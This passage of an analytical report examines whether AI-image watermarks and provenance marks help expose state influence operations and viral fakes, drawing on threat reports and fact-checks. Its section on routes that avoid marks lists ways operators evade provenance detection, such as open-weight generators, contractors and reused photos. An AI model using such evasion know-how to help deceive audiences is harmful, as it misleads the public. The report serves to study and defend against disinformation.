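OpenAI can identify images made with its own tools because it has records of its users' requests. It reported that an account on X posted a ChatGPT-generated cartoon of President Trump as part of an operation of Chinese origin, which the company named "Tech and Tariffs". Nobody would mistake a cartoon for a photograph, so a label identifying it as AI-generated would do little to correct a false belief.

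OpenAI keeps finding such users. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of banned accounts that probably originated in China. According to its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), one Chinese network used ChatGPT to generate social media posts for a covert campaign against new American data centres. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), also from OpenAI, described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as an expert community based in Israel.

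Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the Russian operators used VPNs to hide their location. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports possible links between Dark Clark and a successor of the influence operations once tied to the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company. Dark Clark targeted Latin America, and its operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

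These fakes were a minority of the work. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, which gave an American company detailed accounts of a covert operation. That was far riskier for them than posting a watermarked picture, because a watermark identifies only the software.

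The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen publications, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators' social media comments attracted little attention. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) points out that some of the articles may have made legitimate arguments and that readers were misled mainly about the author. Marking an AI illustration in such an article can't correct that deception.

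### A campaign for an Israeli ministry

Most published cases concern Russia, China and Iran, but democratic governments also pay for covert campaigns. In early 2024 researchers found a network of fake accounts on X that targeted politicians and other users in the United States and Canada. Meta and OpenAI attributed the campaign to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm. The New York Times, Haaretz and the Israeli watchdog FakeReporter then revealed that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had funded it.

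More than 100 accounts in an operation probably run by the same group used lifelike AI portraits as profile pictures. *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, DFRLab, concludes that the portraits probably came from Midjourney, a hosted generator. DFRLab noticed that several accounts showed slightly different versions of the same man. Midjourney produces images in sets of four and can vary a character between pictures. This is reasonable evidence, but other generators can also vary a character.

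These portraits made invented people look real without depicting any event. A platform could use marks on profile pictures to find suspicious accounts. A group of 100 new accounts with marked portraits and similar opinions would be a strong signal. One marked portrait would be weaker evidence, because many honest people also use AI for their profile pictures.

### The Russian embassy's selfie

Governments also post synthetic images under their own names. In September 2026, after the BRICS group of emerging economies held its summit in India, Russia's embassy in South Africa posted a picture of Vladimir Putin apparently taking a selfie with nine other leaders. In the caption, the embassy called BRICS a superpower. Two of the leaders in the picture, the presidents of Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, hadn't attended the summit.

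Fact-checkers quickly identified the picture as AI-generated. On 14 September, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) relied on three forensic detectors and found no credible news organisation using the image. Two days later, Maldita.es' *No, este 'selfie' de Putin en la cumbre de los BRICS* (2026) reported that the picture had a SynthID watermark. The same day, Summers's *Russian embassy's Putin selfie is an AI-generated fake* used OpenAI's verification tool to confirm that OpenAI's software had made the picture. The two results are consistent because OpenAI has added Google's SynthID to its images since May.

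The watermark was more conclusive than the detectors and also identified the company. It was still readable after the embassy posted the picture on X and Instagram, but it didn't stop the picture from spreading. Selfies of this kind, shared by official Russian diplomatic accounts, drew millions of views, according to 24 Канал's *Вірусні селфі Путіна та лідерів БРІКС виявилися підробкою штучного інтелекту* (2026).

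Even without the watermark, fact-checkers could have exposed the picture by checking the summit's guest list. A second selfie, which OpenAI's tool also recognised, included a former Iranian president who died in 2024. The watermark would have mattered more if every leader in the picture had attended the summit.

The case is poor evidence for what mandates add, because OpenAI adopted the watermark before the European and Californian duties took effect. It is also unclear who made the picture. Embassy staff may have generated it, or may have found it online and posted it without checking.

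Euronews' *Russia shares AI-generated Putin selfie* (2026) describes the embassy's post as part of a growing trend of politicians and public institutions in Europe sharing AI images, and cites researchers who warn that this can undermine public trust. Marks are especially useful for such posts because the account's owner is already known, and an elected government has to answer to voters if a picture it presents as real turns out to be synthetic.

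### Routes that avoid marks

A government has several ways to avoid provenance marks on its AI-generated images, even if the legal exclusion for national security doesn't apply. The table compares the evidence for each.

| Route | Evidence that states use it for images | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Run an open-weight generator | Suspected | Flux pictures in Operation Overload |
| Use a provider beyond the law's reach | Possible | Chinese-language users asking about DeepSeek, for cyberattacks |
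| Build its own generator | Possible | The GoLaxy papers |
| Hire a contractor | Documented | STOIC |
| Use old, edited or staged pictures | Documented | Operation Overload |
| Share a fake that someone else made | Documented | RT and the false Pentagon explosion |

CopyCop makes the first route very plausible. An organisation that can run Llama on its own servers can also run an image model, and investigators would have difficulty detecting it. They identified Llama largely because CopyCop's operators published the model's replies by mistake, whereas an image model doesn't write such replies into its pictures.

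There is less evidence of operators using foreign providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions Chinese-language users who sought help with phishing and malware and asked how to automate more of it with DeepSeek, a language model from China. For images, a foreign provider that follows its own country's rules may be nearly as useful to an operator as one that follows none, because Chinese generators add a metadata label that a screenshot removes and Western platforms often fail to read.

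A state could also build a generator that adds no mark. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe systems that profile users and produce tailored content for large influence operations. As of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign. The documents also don't establish that anyone trained a new image model, since a company could build such a system around an existing one. Good open-weight models are free, so a government has little reason to pay for its own unless it needs something they can't do.

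State-linked campaigns often use contractors. The US Treasury and Meta have linked Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that imitated Western news sites, to two Russian companies as well as the government, and OpenAI thought Bogus Bylines looked like the work of a commercial firm. Hiring a contractor hides the client but doesn't remove marks from the images. If STOIC's portraits did come from Midjourney and the firm generated similar ones there today, California's law would require Midjourney to add a hidden disclosure, whoever STOIC's client was. To avoid marks, a contractor would still have to use one of the other routes.

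Reusing old photographs takes the least effort. Recorded Future (2024) found that Operation Overload frequently recycles public photographs and video. Debunk.org, one of the campaign's targets, analysed 339 of its emails in *AI-powered propaganda*. More than 80% of the visual material was disinformation, while just over half was altered or AI-generated. At least about three in ten of the visuals were therefore disinformation that used unaltered pictures.

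Operators can also stage real events. Dark Clark's operators wrote that they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, the Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. According to NPR, OpenAI considers this influence operation apparently the widest-reaching it has found. The operation needed no AI images, and any photographs of the event would have been genuine.

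Finally, a state can spread a fake image that someone else made. In 2023 a synthetic picture of an explosion near the Pentagon went viral, and the verified account of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, shared it. Whether such a picture carries a mark depends on its maker, who may be a casual hoaxer using an ordinary app. A mandate that works on hoaxers could therefore also expose some of the fakes that states spread.

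### Why operators use marked tools

Capable operators sometimes use marked images, although critics of mandates often assume that they will always avoid them. A government account posted a watermarked image from OpenAI, and covert operators in Russia, China and Iran have used ChatGPT despite the risk that the company would notice them. DFRLab describes fake Facebook accounts that promoted a pro-Kremlin party in Moldova with portraits from DALL·E 2. The generator's visible mark was still in the corner of each picture, where anyone could have cropped it out.

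Haste explains much of this. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russian operators wanted a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that taking one helped get them caught. Operators who owe a demanding boss weekly reports may care more about the deadline than about secrecy. Falsos Amigos made the same kind of mistake when it left a request for a logo in its website's code.

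Free tools save money, but hosted generators still make the best images. CopyCop's faulty articles show that an operator can lose quality by leaving hosted models. The loss may be smaller for images, because an operator doesn't have to remove a model's political bias before using it to generate a picture of a burning car.

Some operators don't mind exposure. Operation Overload tells fact-checkers about its own fakes, and many of the campaigns that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed prioritize quantity over credibility. DFRLab found AI-generated pictures of Kenyan protesters with Russian flags. The pictures didn't seem intended to look real. They illustrated an accusation, as a cartoon would, so viewers would have learned nothing new from a label.

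Before 2026, however, avoiding marks brought little benefit. OpenAI's images had only metadata, which platforms often removed, and most platforms labelled fewer than half of the AI images that auditors posted. An operator who ignored marks in 2025 may have correctly judged that nobody would read them. Most of the image cases also predate the legal duties. STOIC's portraits date from 2024 or earlier, and the Flux pictures from May 2025 or earlier. These cases come from a time when marks were easy to lose, so they can't show how many operators will switch to unmarked generators once platforms read watermarks reliably.

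Operators also had reasons unrelated to marks to leave hosted generators. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy note that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of American politicians in the month before the 2024 US election. Refusals prevent an operator from getting the picture at all, while a mark only makes the picture easier to identify. But providers can relax their rules, and by September 2026 somebody had used OpenAI's software to generate a picture of ten world leaders.

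The invented figures for a state-linked operation are based on the assumption that it would switch to unmarked generators for nine-tenths of the images it had been making with compliant ones. Marks would then expose about 1% of its output. If it switched for only half of those images, marks would expose 6%. The cases make the lower rate plausible for hurried, badly supervised operations, but nine-tenths may be too low for a small team that needs one convincing forgery.

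### Operations missing from the record

Hosted tools are probably overrepresented in the published cases of state-linked campaigns. An AI company can read its own users' prompts, so it finds hosted operations easily. Nobody has such records for a downloaded model on a private server. Suppose that 50 operations use hosted generators and 50 run open weights. If investigators uncover and publish 60% of the hosted operations and 10% of the others, there would be 30 hosted cases and five open-weight ones, and hosted tools would account for 86% of known cases.

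Mina notes that investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic could see instructions and data that journalists rarely see. In one Iran-related case, an operator gave Anthropic's Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an activist and told it to imitate the activist's writing. An outsider who saw only the finished messages would have been unlikely to discover this.

Even these companies see only part of an operation. OpenAI found that an operation Anthropic had exposed in 2025 was run by an actor whose accounts OpenAI had shut down in 2024. It made the connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail. If the actor had switched to a downloaded model instead, OpenAI might not have learned that it was still active. A company that bans an account can therefore conclude that a campaign has ended when the actor has only changed tools.

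Careless campaigns are also easier for outsiders to find. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude that AI has made influence operations faster and cheaper but that their content remains poor and their audiences small. They reviewed publicly documented campaigns, and they acknowledge that sophisticated state campaigns still exist. An operation that posted a few convincing forgeries from trusted accounts might never appear in such a review.

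For its report *More sophistication, less slop*, Two Six Technologies trained software to find Russian and Chinese influence accounts on X and compared their activity in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It found that the accounts use AI to add images and translations to their posts and are adapting to avoid X's bot detection. The full report is available only on request, and nobody has confirmed who runs many of the accounts. Still, the method works whichever company's AI the operators use, so it may catch campaigns that OpenAI can't see.

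Investigators' choice of targets creates another bias. OpenAI describes its work as a defence against "authoritarian regimes and their proxies", and its reports focus on Russia, China and Iran. In the STOIC case, companies identified the marketing firm, but journalists and a watchdog group revealed the ministry behind it. Covert campaigns by other democratic governments may be rare, or investigators may look for them less often.

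Figures for reach are no more reliable. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels with AI-generated thumbnails, got 120 million views, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found little sign of genuine engagement. Operators also exaggerate to their employers. OpenAI found that Dark Clark's staff took credit for events they hadn't caused, so even a campaign's internal reports can't establish how much influence it had.

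## What fact-checkers' records show

Fact-checkers examine pictures that are spreading, whoever made them, and publish how they judged them, whereas threat reports start with operators whom investigators have already caught. Since OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID watermark in May 2026, fact-checkers have often included the result of a watermark detector, so their records show how watermarks perform on pictures that people tried to pass off as real.

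### Fakes exposed by a watermark

Mitch McConnell, a US senator from Kentucky, went to hospital after an emergency call on 14 June 2026 and was then rarely seen in public. On 7 July an X account posted a picture of him in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, which spread on X and Reddit. The American fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the picture and had debunked it by the next day, according to Сизов (2026), in *Система детектора дипфейків Google використана для розвінчання містифікації Макконнелла*, a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report. Snopes told its newsletter readers that the picture was no proof of the senator's condition.

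Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, ran the picture through OpenAI's verification tool, which found the watermark and attributed the picture to OpenAI's software. The watermark had survived screenshots on both sites, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Seven weeks earlier, before OpenAI adopted SynthID, the same picture would have carried only signed metadata, which the first screenshot would have removed. The case is therefore good evidence that adding a watermark to signed metadata helps, but weaker evidence for mandates, because the European and Californian duties didn't start until August.

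British fact-checkers have had similar results. In September, the fact-checking charity Full Fact used SynthID to trace a picture of the home secretary to OpenAI's tools, as described in *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026). It also found the watermark in images covered by *Fake pictures of Katie Hopkins in hospital shared online*, about a British media personality, and *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026). The table shows other signs that some of these images were fake. Its last row comes from Summers's *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*.

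| Picture | Watermark | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mitch McConnell on life support | SynthID, from OpenAI | Tubes that merge, distorted monitors, no news reports |
| Katie Hopkins in hospital (three pictures) | SynthID, from Google | Scar and dressing in a different place each time |
| Protesters outside the Eiffel Tower | SynthID | Visual glitches |
| Paris burning, seen from the air | SynthID | No River Seine and no Champ de Mars |

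A careful checker could probably have rejected all of these pictures without the watermark. The watermark added certainty and a test that needs no skill. That advantage will grow as generators make fewer mistakes with tubes and hands.

The people who made these pictures seem to have done little to avoid marks. In March 2026, X users shared pictures of American soldiers supposedly captured by Iran, and PolitiFact noticed that some still had Google Gemini's visible logo in the corner. Such carelessness fits casual hoaxers, the group a mandate should reach most easily.

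### The Paris couple

The best-documented case shows how much damage a marked picture can do before anyone reads the mark. On the evening of 17 October 2026, during unrest in Paris, a police commentator on the French news channel BFMTV told viewers about a police source's message that attackers had supposedly robbed a couple aged about 80 near the Place de la République and left them almost naked.

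A picture of the couple appeared on X the same day. Summers reports that it came from Infos-Israel.News and that the original post carried an AI flag. The site's director told the BBC that its team had made the picture with ChatGPT. Others then shared the picture without the flag. The oldest unflagged post that the Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es found is from 12:28 on 18 October. They published *No, esta imagen de una pareja de ancianos semidesnudos* (2026) at 17:00 the next day, about 29 hours later.

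One X post of the picture had more than three million views by 19 October, according to figures from the French broadcaster TF1 in EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026). A week later, Summers was still correcting a video in which an Australian man presented the picture as real.

The mark was easy to read, since Google had opened its detector to everyone ten days before the riots (Kohli, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026). A Lead Stories fact-checker put the picture through that detector and OpenAI's, and both recognised it (*FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing*, 2026). Google's detector covers marks from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Korean internet company Kakao.

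In the formula for the exposed share, the picture counts as one from a compliant generator whose mark survived. The delay was in reading the mark and acting on it. A label at upload could have warned many of the three million viewers, but the fact-check the next day reached most of them too late, if at all. X labelled only four of the nine AI images that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded in September.

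A public detector doesn't close this gap by itself, because people still have to doubt a picture before they check it. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact in March 2026, 5% of British adults said they would be most likely to use an AI tool to check doubtful political information during an election campaign, compared with 27% who said a fact-checking website. The poll predates Google's public detector.

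In this case, the site that made the picture disclosed that it was AI-generated, and the people who misled others with it didn't choose the generator. Someone who merely reposts a striking picture can't switch to an unmarked model, and may not know that the picture is synthetic. Marks can therefore keep exposing this kind of deception even if every deliberate forger moves to open-weight models.

#### A false picture of an unconfirmed event

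The watermark showed where the picture came from, but not whether anyone had robbed an elderly couple. The Paris prosecutor's office said on 19 October that it had no information to support the story and urged caution. Libération's fact-checkers asked the BFMTV commentator to confirm the report, and he didn't. Lead Stories therefore called the picture fake and the incident unconfirmed.

In the experiments on labels, many participants treated an AI label as a judgement on the claim as well as the picture. A viewer who learned that the Paris picture was synthetic might conclude that the attack was invented, although nobody had shown that. If the police had later confirmed the attack, people who had spread the fake could have claimed that the fact-checkers were wrong.

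### Verdicts without a watermark

A second doubtful hospital picture connected to McConnell's health appeared on the weekend of 18 July, and social media users attributed it to the senator's staff. This time the verdict was based on tracing the source. Payne (2026), in *NO EVIDENCE Mitch McConnell's Staff Posted Hospital Photo Containing Possible AI Glitches*, did not find the picture on any of the senator's official channels, and found no credible news organisation that had received it from the Senate office. A representative of that office said, "If it's not on our website, then no, I cannot confirm."

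Lead Stories was more certain in the first headline, where it wrote that the picture "Was Generated Using OpenAI", than in the second, where it cited "Possible AI Glitches" and a lack of evidence about who had released the picture. Tracing a source in this way can undermine a caption without establishing how someone made the image. That may be enough for readers who want to know whether the senator is on life support, but it is less useful to a platform deciding whether to add an AI label.

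Source tracing can also produce near certainty. If a checker finds the same photograph in a news archive from an earlier year, the new caption must be false, and no detector is needed. The admission by Infos-Israel.News would have settled the origin of the Paris picture even without its watermark. A picture from a private model has no earlier original and its maker will stay silent, so neither method works on it.

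Forensic detectors are a poor substitute for provenance marks. NewsGuard describes a café video that the detector Hive classified as AI-generated, apparently because a filter or light edit had slightly blurred the background. Other images and videos from the same café confirmed that the video was real. NewsGuard also tested detectors on pictures that AI had altered. ScamAI was the most likely to flag purely cosmetic edits, and Sightengine was the most likely to miss edits that changed an image's meaning.

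Local knowledge often works better. France 24's journalists said the street bollard in the Paris picture didn't match the city's usual style. Checks like this are slow and depend on someone who knows the place. They also fail when the forger knows the place too or has edited a real photograph taken there.

### "Made or edited" with AI

Watermark detectors can also cast doubt on genuine photographs. In October 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after Full Fact investigated.

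The phrase "made or edited" covers very different pictures. Google's software adds SynthID to a finished image, so the same watermark can appear on a fabricated image of a riot and on a real photograph from which someone removed a litter bin. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* describes a check for images that its AI has generated or edited. Full Fact reports in *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* that Google told the charity the watermark can't show which of the two happened.

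Light editing is therefore a plausible explanation for a flag on a real photograph. An aide could have sharpened a politician's picture with an AI tool without mentioning it, or an app could have used AI without the aide noticing. Chance is less likely to explain five cases. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate Google's engineers used in their benchmark, someone would have to check about 5,000 unmarked photographs to expect five false flags. Some of the people who posted the images may also have been mistaken about them, which may be why Full Fact called the images "apparently" real.

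Maldita.es found Google's watermark in the copy of the Paris picture from the oldest post, although the makers had used ChatGPT. A larger version had OpenAI's watermark. Someone may have put the smaller copy through a Google editing tool, or used Google's AI to make a second, very similar picture. Either way, Google's watermark correctly indicated AI involvement but was an unreliable guide to who had started the hoax.

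Providers could reduce this confusion by using a single bit of the short message SynthID can carry to distinguish generated pictures from edited ones. That would help only with new images, and an "edited" label would not show whether the edit removed a litter bin or a body. Signed metadata can describe each edit in more detail, but it is usually gone by the time a fact-checker sees the picture.

The EU's AI Act already makes part of this distinction, because its marking duty doesn't cover standard editing such as minor corrections. A company that marks every touch-up goes further than the Act requires. It catches more subtle manipulation but also puts an AI mark on many honest photographs. If viewers learn that marked pictures are often real, they will take the marks on fakes less seriously.

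#### Errors between the detector and the user

Some false results have had nothing to do with the watermark. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) used Gemini to check a doctored photograph that the White House had posted on X. Gemini first reported that the picture contained markers of Google's AI tools, but in the third test it reported that Google's AI hadn't made the picture.

Six months later, *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* (Schenk, 2026) described a specific fault. Schenk gave Gemini a real photograph and an AI picture in the same chat, then repeated the test in the opposite order and with videos. In all four chats, Gemini gave the second file the first file's result. A person who checked an AI picture and then a real one would have been told that both were synthetic. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the fault.

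A detected mark is strong evidence only if the user receives the detector's actual result, and a chatbot that mixes up two files may report the wrong one. Google's separate detector website removes one source of error because fact-checkers no longer need a chatbot to get the result.

### Real photographs dismissed as fake

On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. During the funerals a few days later, Iran's foreign minister shared a picture of many small new graves in rows. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. Later verification confirmed that it was authentic, according to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, an article by Rigot and Mahsa Alimardani (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment.

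Iran's government had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, so many people had reason to distrust the minister. Bereaved parents were left to prove that their children were dead. This is the liar's dividend in a harsher setting than a political scandal, although some of those who rejected the photograph may have sincerely believed it was fake.

Ordinary people can face the same accusation. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced within Gaza, was raising money online for food when users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation. They pointed to garbled English on his blanket, which is common on cheap textiles. Fact-checkers have good reason to list garbled text and odd hands as signs of AI, but real objects have misprints often enough to make such signs dangerous when amateurs rely on them.

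On 12 July, Senator McConnell's office released a photograph of him with a newspaper to show that he was alive. Someone then circulated a sharp close-up, in which the newspaper's text was gibberish, as supposed proof that the photograph was fake. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, found that AI had invented the text in the close-up. In the original, the newspaper was blurred, and its layout matched that day's sports section of The Washington Post.

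#### Whether a marking law could have helped

A mandate would have done little to authenticate the Minab photograph. It would have had no AI mark, but the absence of a mark is weak evidence that an image is real while so many generators add none. The minister's critics could have replied that Iran had used an unmarked model.

The law might have helped with a different picture, a widely shared fake image of a funeral for children killed by a missile strike in Iran, which Full Fact (2026) mentions in its annual report. Fakes like that make real photographs of such a funeral easier to dismiss. If the maker had used a compliant generator, a label applied promptly would at least have distinguished the fake from the real photographs.

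Marks could also make real photographs look fake. If a sympathiser had sharpened the photograph of the graves with an AI tool before reposting it, a detector would have found a valid watermark, and the label "made or edited with AI" would have seemed to confirm that the graves were invented. The case of the enlarged newspaper suggests this can happen easily, because a mark on the false close-up could have misled people about the original photograph too.

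#### Signing photographs in the camera

The opposite approach is to give real photographs a credential. A camera that supports signed metadata can attach a record, with the time and perhaps the place, as soon as someone takes a picture. Anyone with the intact file can check that this camera produced it. Such a record would have let people refute the accusation about the graves at Minab directly, without days of verification.

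For a signed record to help, the photographer would need a suitable camera, which many people in a bombed town don't have, and the record would have to survive social networks and editing. Press offices crop photographs too. When people suspected that a later picture of McConnell was AI-generated or reused, an expert told PolitiFact that the version on the senator's website appeared to be a simple crop of a larger image.

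Even a perfect provenance record would show only that a camera had photographed rows of graves on a certain day, not who was buried there or who had killed them. A forger could also use a signing camera to photograph a fake image on a good screen or print, and the new photo would carry a valid signature. Recording the time and place could endanger the photographer, especially under a government that punishes witnesses.

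Trust would remain a problem. Someone who believes the Iranian state invents massacres may also believe it can tamper with a camera, and the formal analysis by Golaszewski and colleagues lends some support to such doubts about signed metadata. Signing is more promising for news agencies, which own the right equipment, keep original files and have reputations to protect. It would help least when the only picture comes from a witness with an old phone.

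### AI's share of false claims

Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Full Fact suspected AI in only four of the checks it published in November 2024, but in at least 27 in October 2025. It published more than 750 checks and related pieces in 2025, or about 63 a month, so 27 would be over 40% of an average month's output. The share evidently varies, or the charity counted differently for the two figures.

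About three-quarters of the falsehoods that Full Fact checks therefore don't consist of AI-generated content. The charity finds that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication. Examples include statistics without a timeframe and election leaflets with bar charts out of proportion to their numbers. During the French unrest, Maldita.es likewise checked both the picture of the couple and real videos that people had wrongly presented as scenes from the student protests. Provenance marks on AI images can't address misleading uses of genuine material.

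AI content also varies in how much harm it could do. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a joint project with the University of Westminster, assessed 112 items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026, including videos, audio, altered images and false statements by chatbots. The researchers judged that 94 items left people with a substantively false understanding, but that only 46 of the 112 (41%) had real potential to contribute to a specific harm such as violence, fraud or damage to health. These are judgements about possible consequences, and the researchers describe the items as a snapshot, not an exhaustive sample.

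Of every 100 falsehoods that Full Fact checks, slightly fewer than 25 are AI-generated. The deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected in August suggest that 30% to 50% of these carry a readable mark. If so, marks could expose roughly 7 to 12 of the 100. If 41% of the AI-generated falsehoods could do real harm, and these are marked as often as the rest, marks could expose about 3 to 5 harmful falsehoods per 100 checked.

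Both estimates probably overstate how much marks would help. The one-quarter figure includes audio and video, so the share for images alone is smaller, and people who intend harm have more reason than others to avoid marks. But fact-checkers handle claims one at a time, and quickly dismissing a dozen of every hundred would free them to work on the rest. Marking all AI content would still leave at least 75 of every 100 claims unaffected.

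#### What fact-checkers choose to record

A fact-checker's archive is a poor sample of what circulates. Full Fact warns that its checks are cases it chose to write about and don't necessarily reflect how common AI content is. Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading, seem to matter and might be possible to prove or disprove. They rarely see what people send in private messages, and they won't check a forgery so convincing that nobody questions it.

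Watermarks also bias fact-checkers' records, because they make fakes easier to prove. Suppose that half of 100 widely shared fakes carry a readable mark. If checkers publish verdicts on 80% of the marked fakes, which take a minute to confirm, and on 40% of the others, their archive will contain 40 marked fakes and 20 unmarked ones. Someone who counted the entries would conclude that two-thirds of fakes carry marks.

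Repetition can distort the counts further. At least nine outlets examined the picture of the Paris couple. The last was the Mediterranean fact-checking network MedDMO, which published *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated* (Theodosiou, 2026) on 28 October. A database of published checks would count that picture nine times. A better database would count each picture once, record which detectors the checkers tried, and include the cases they abandoned because they couldn't reach a verdict.
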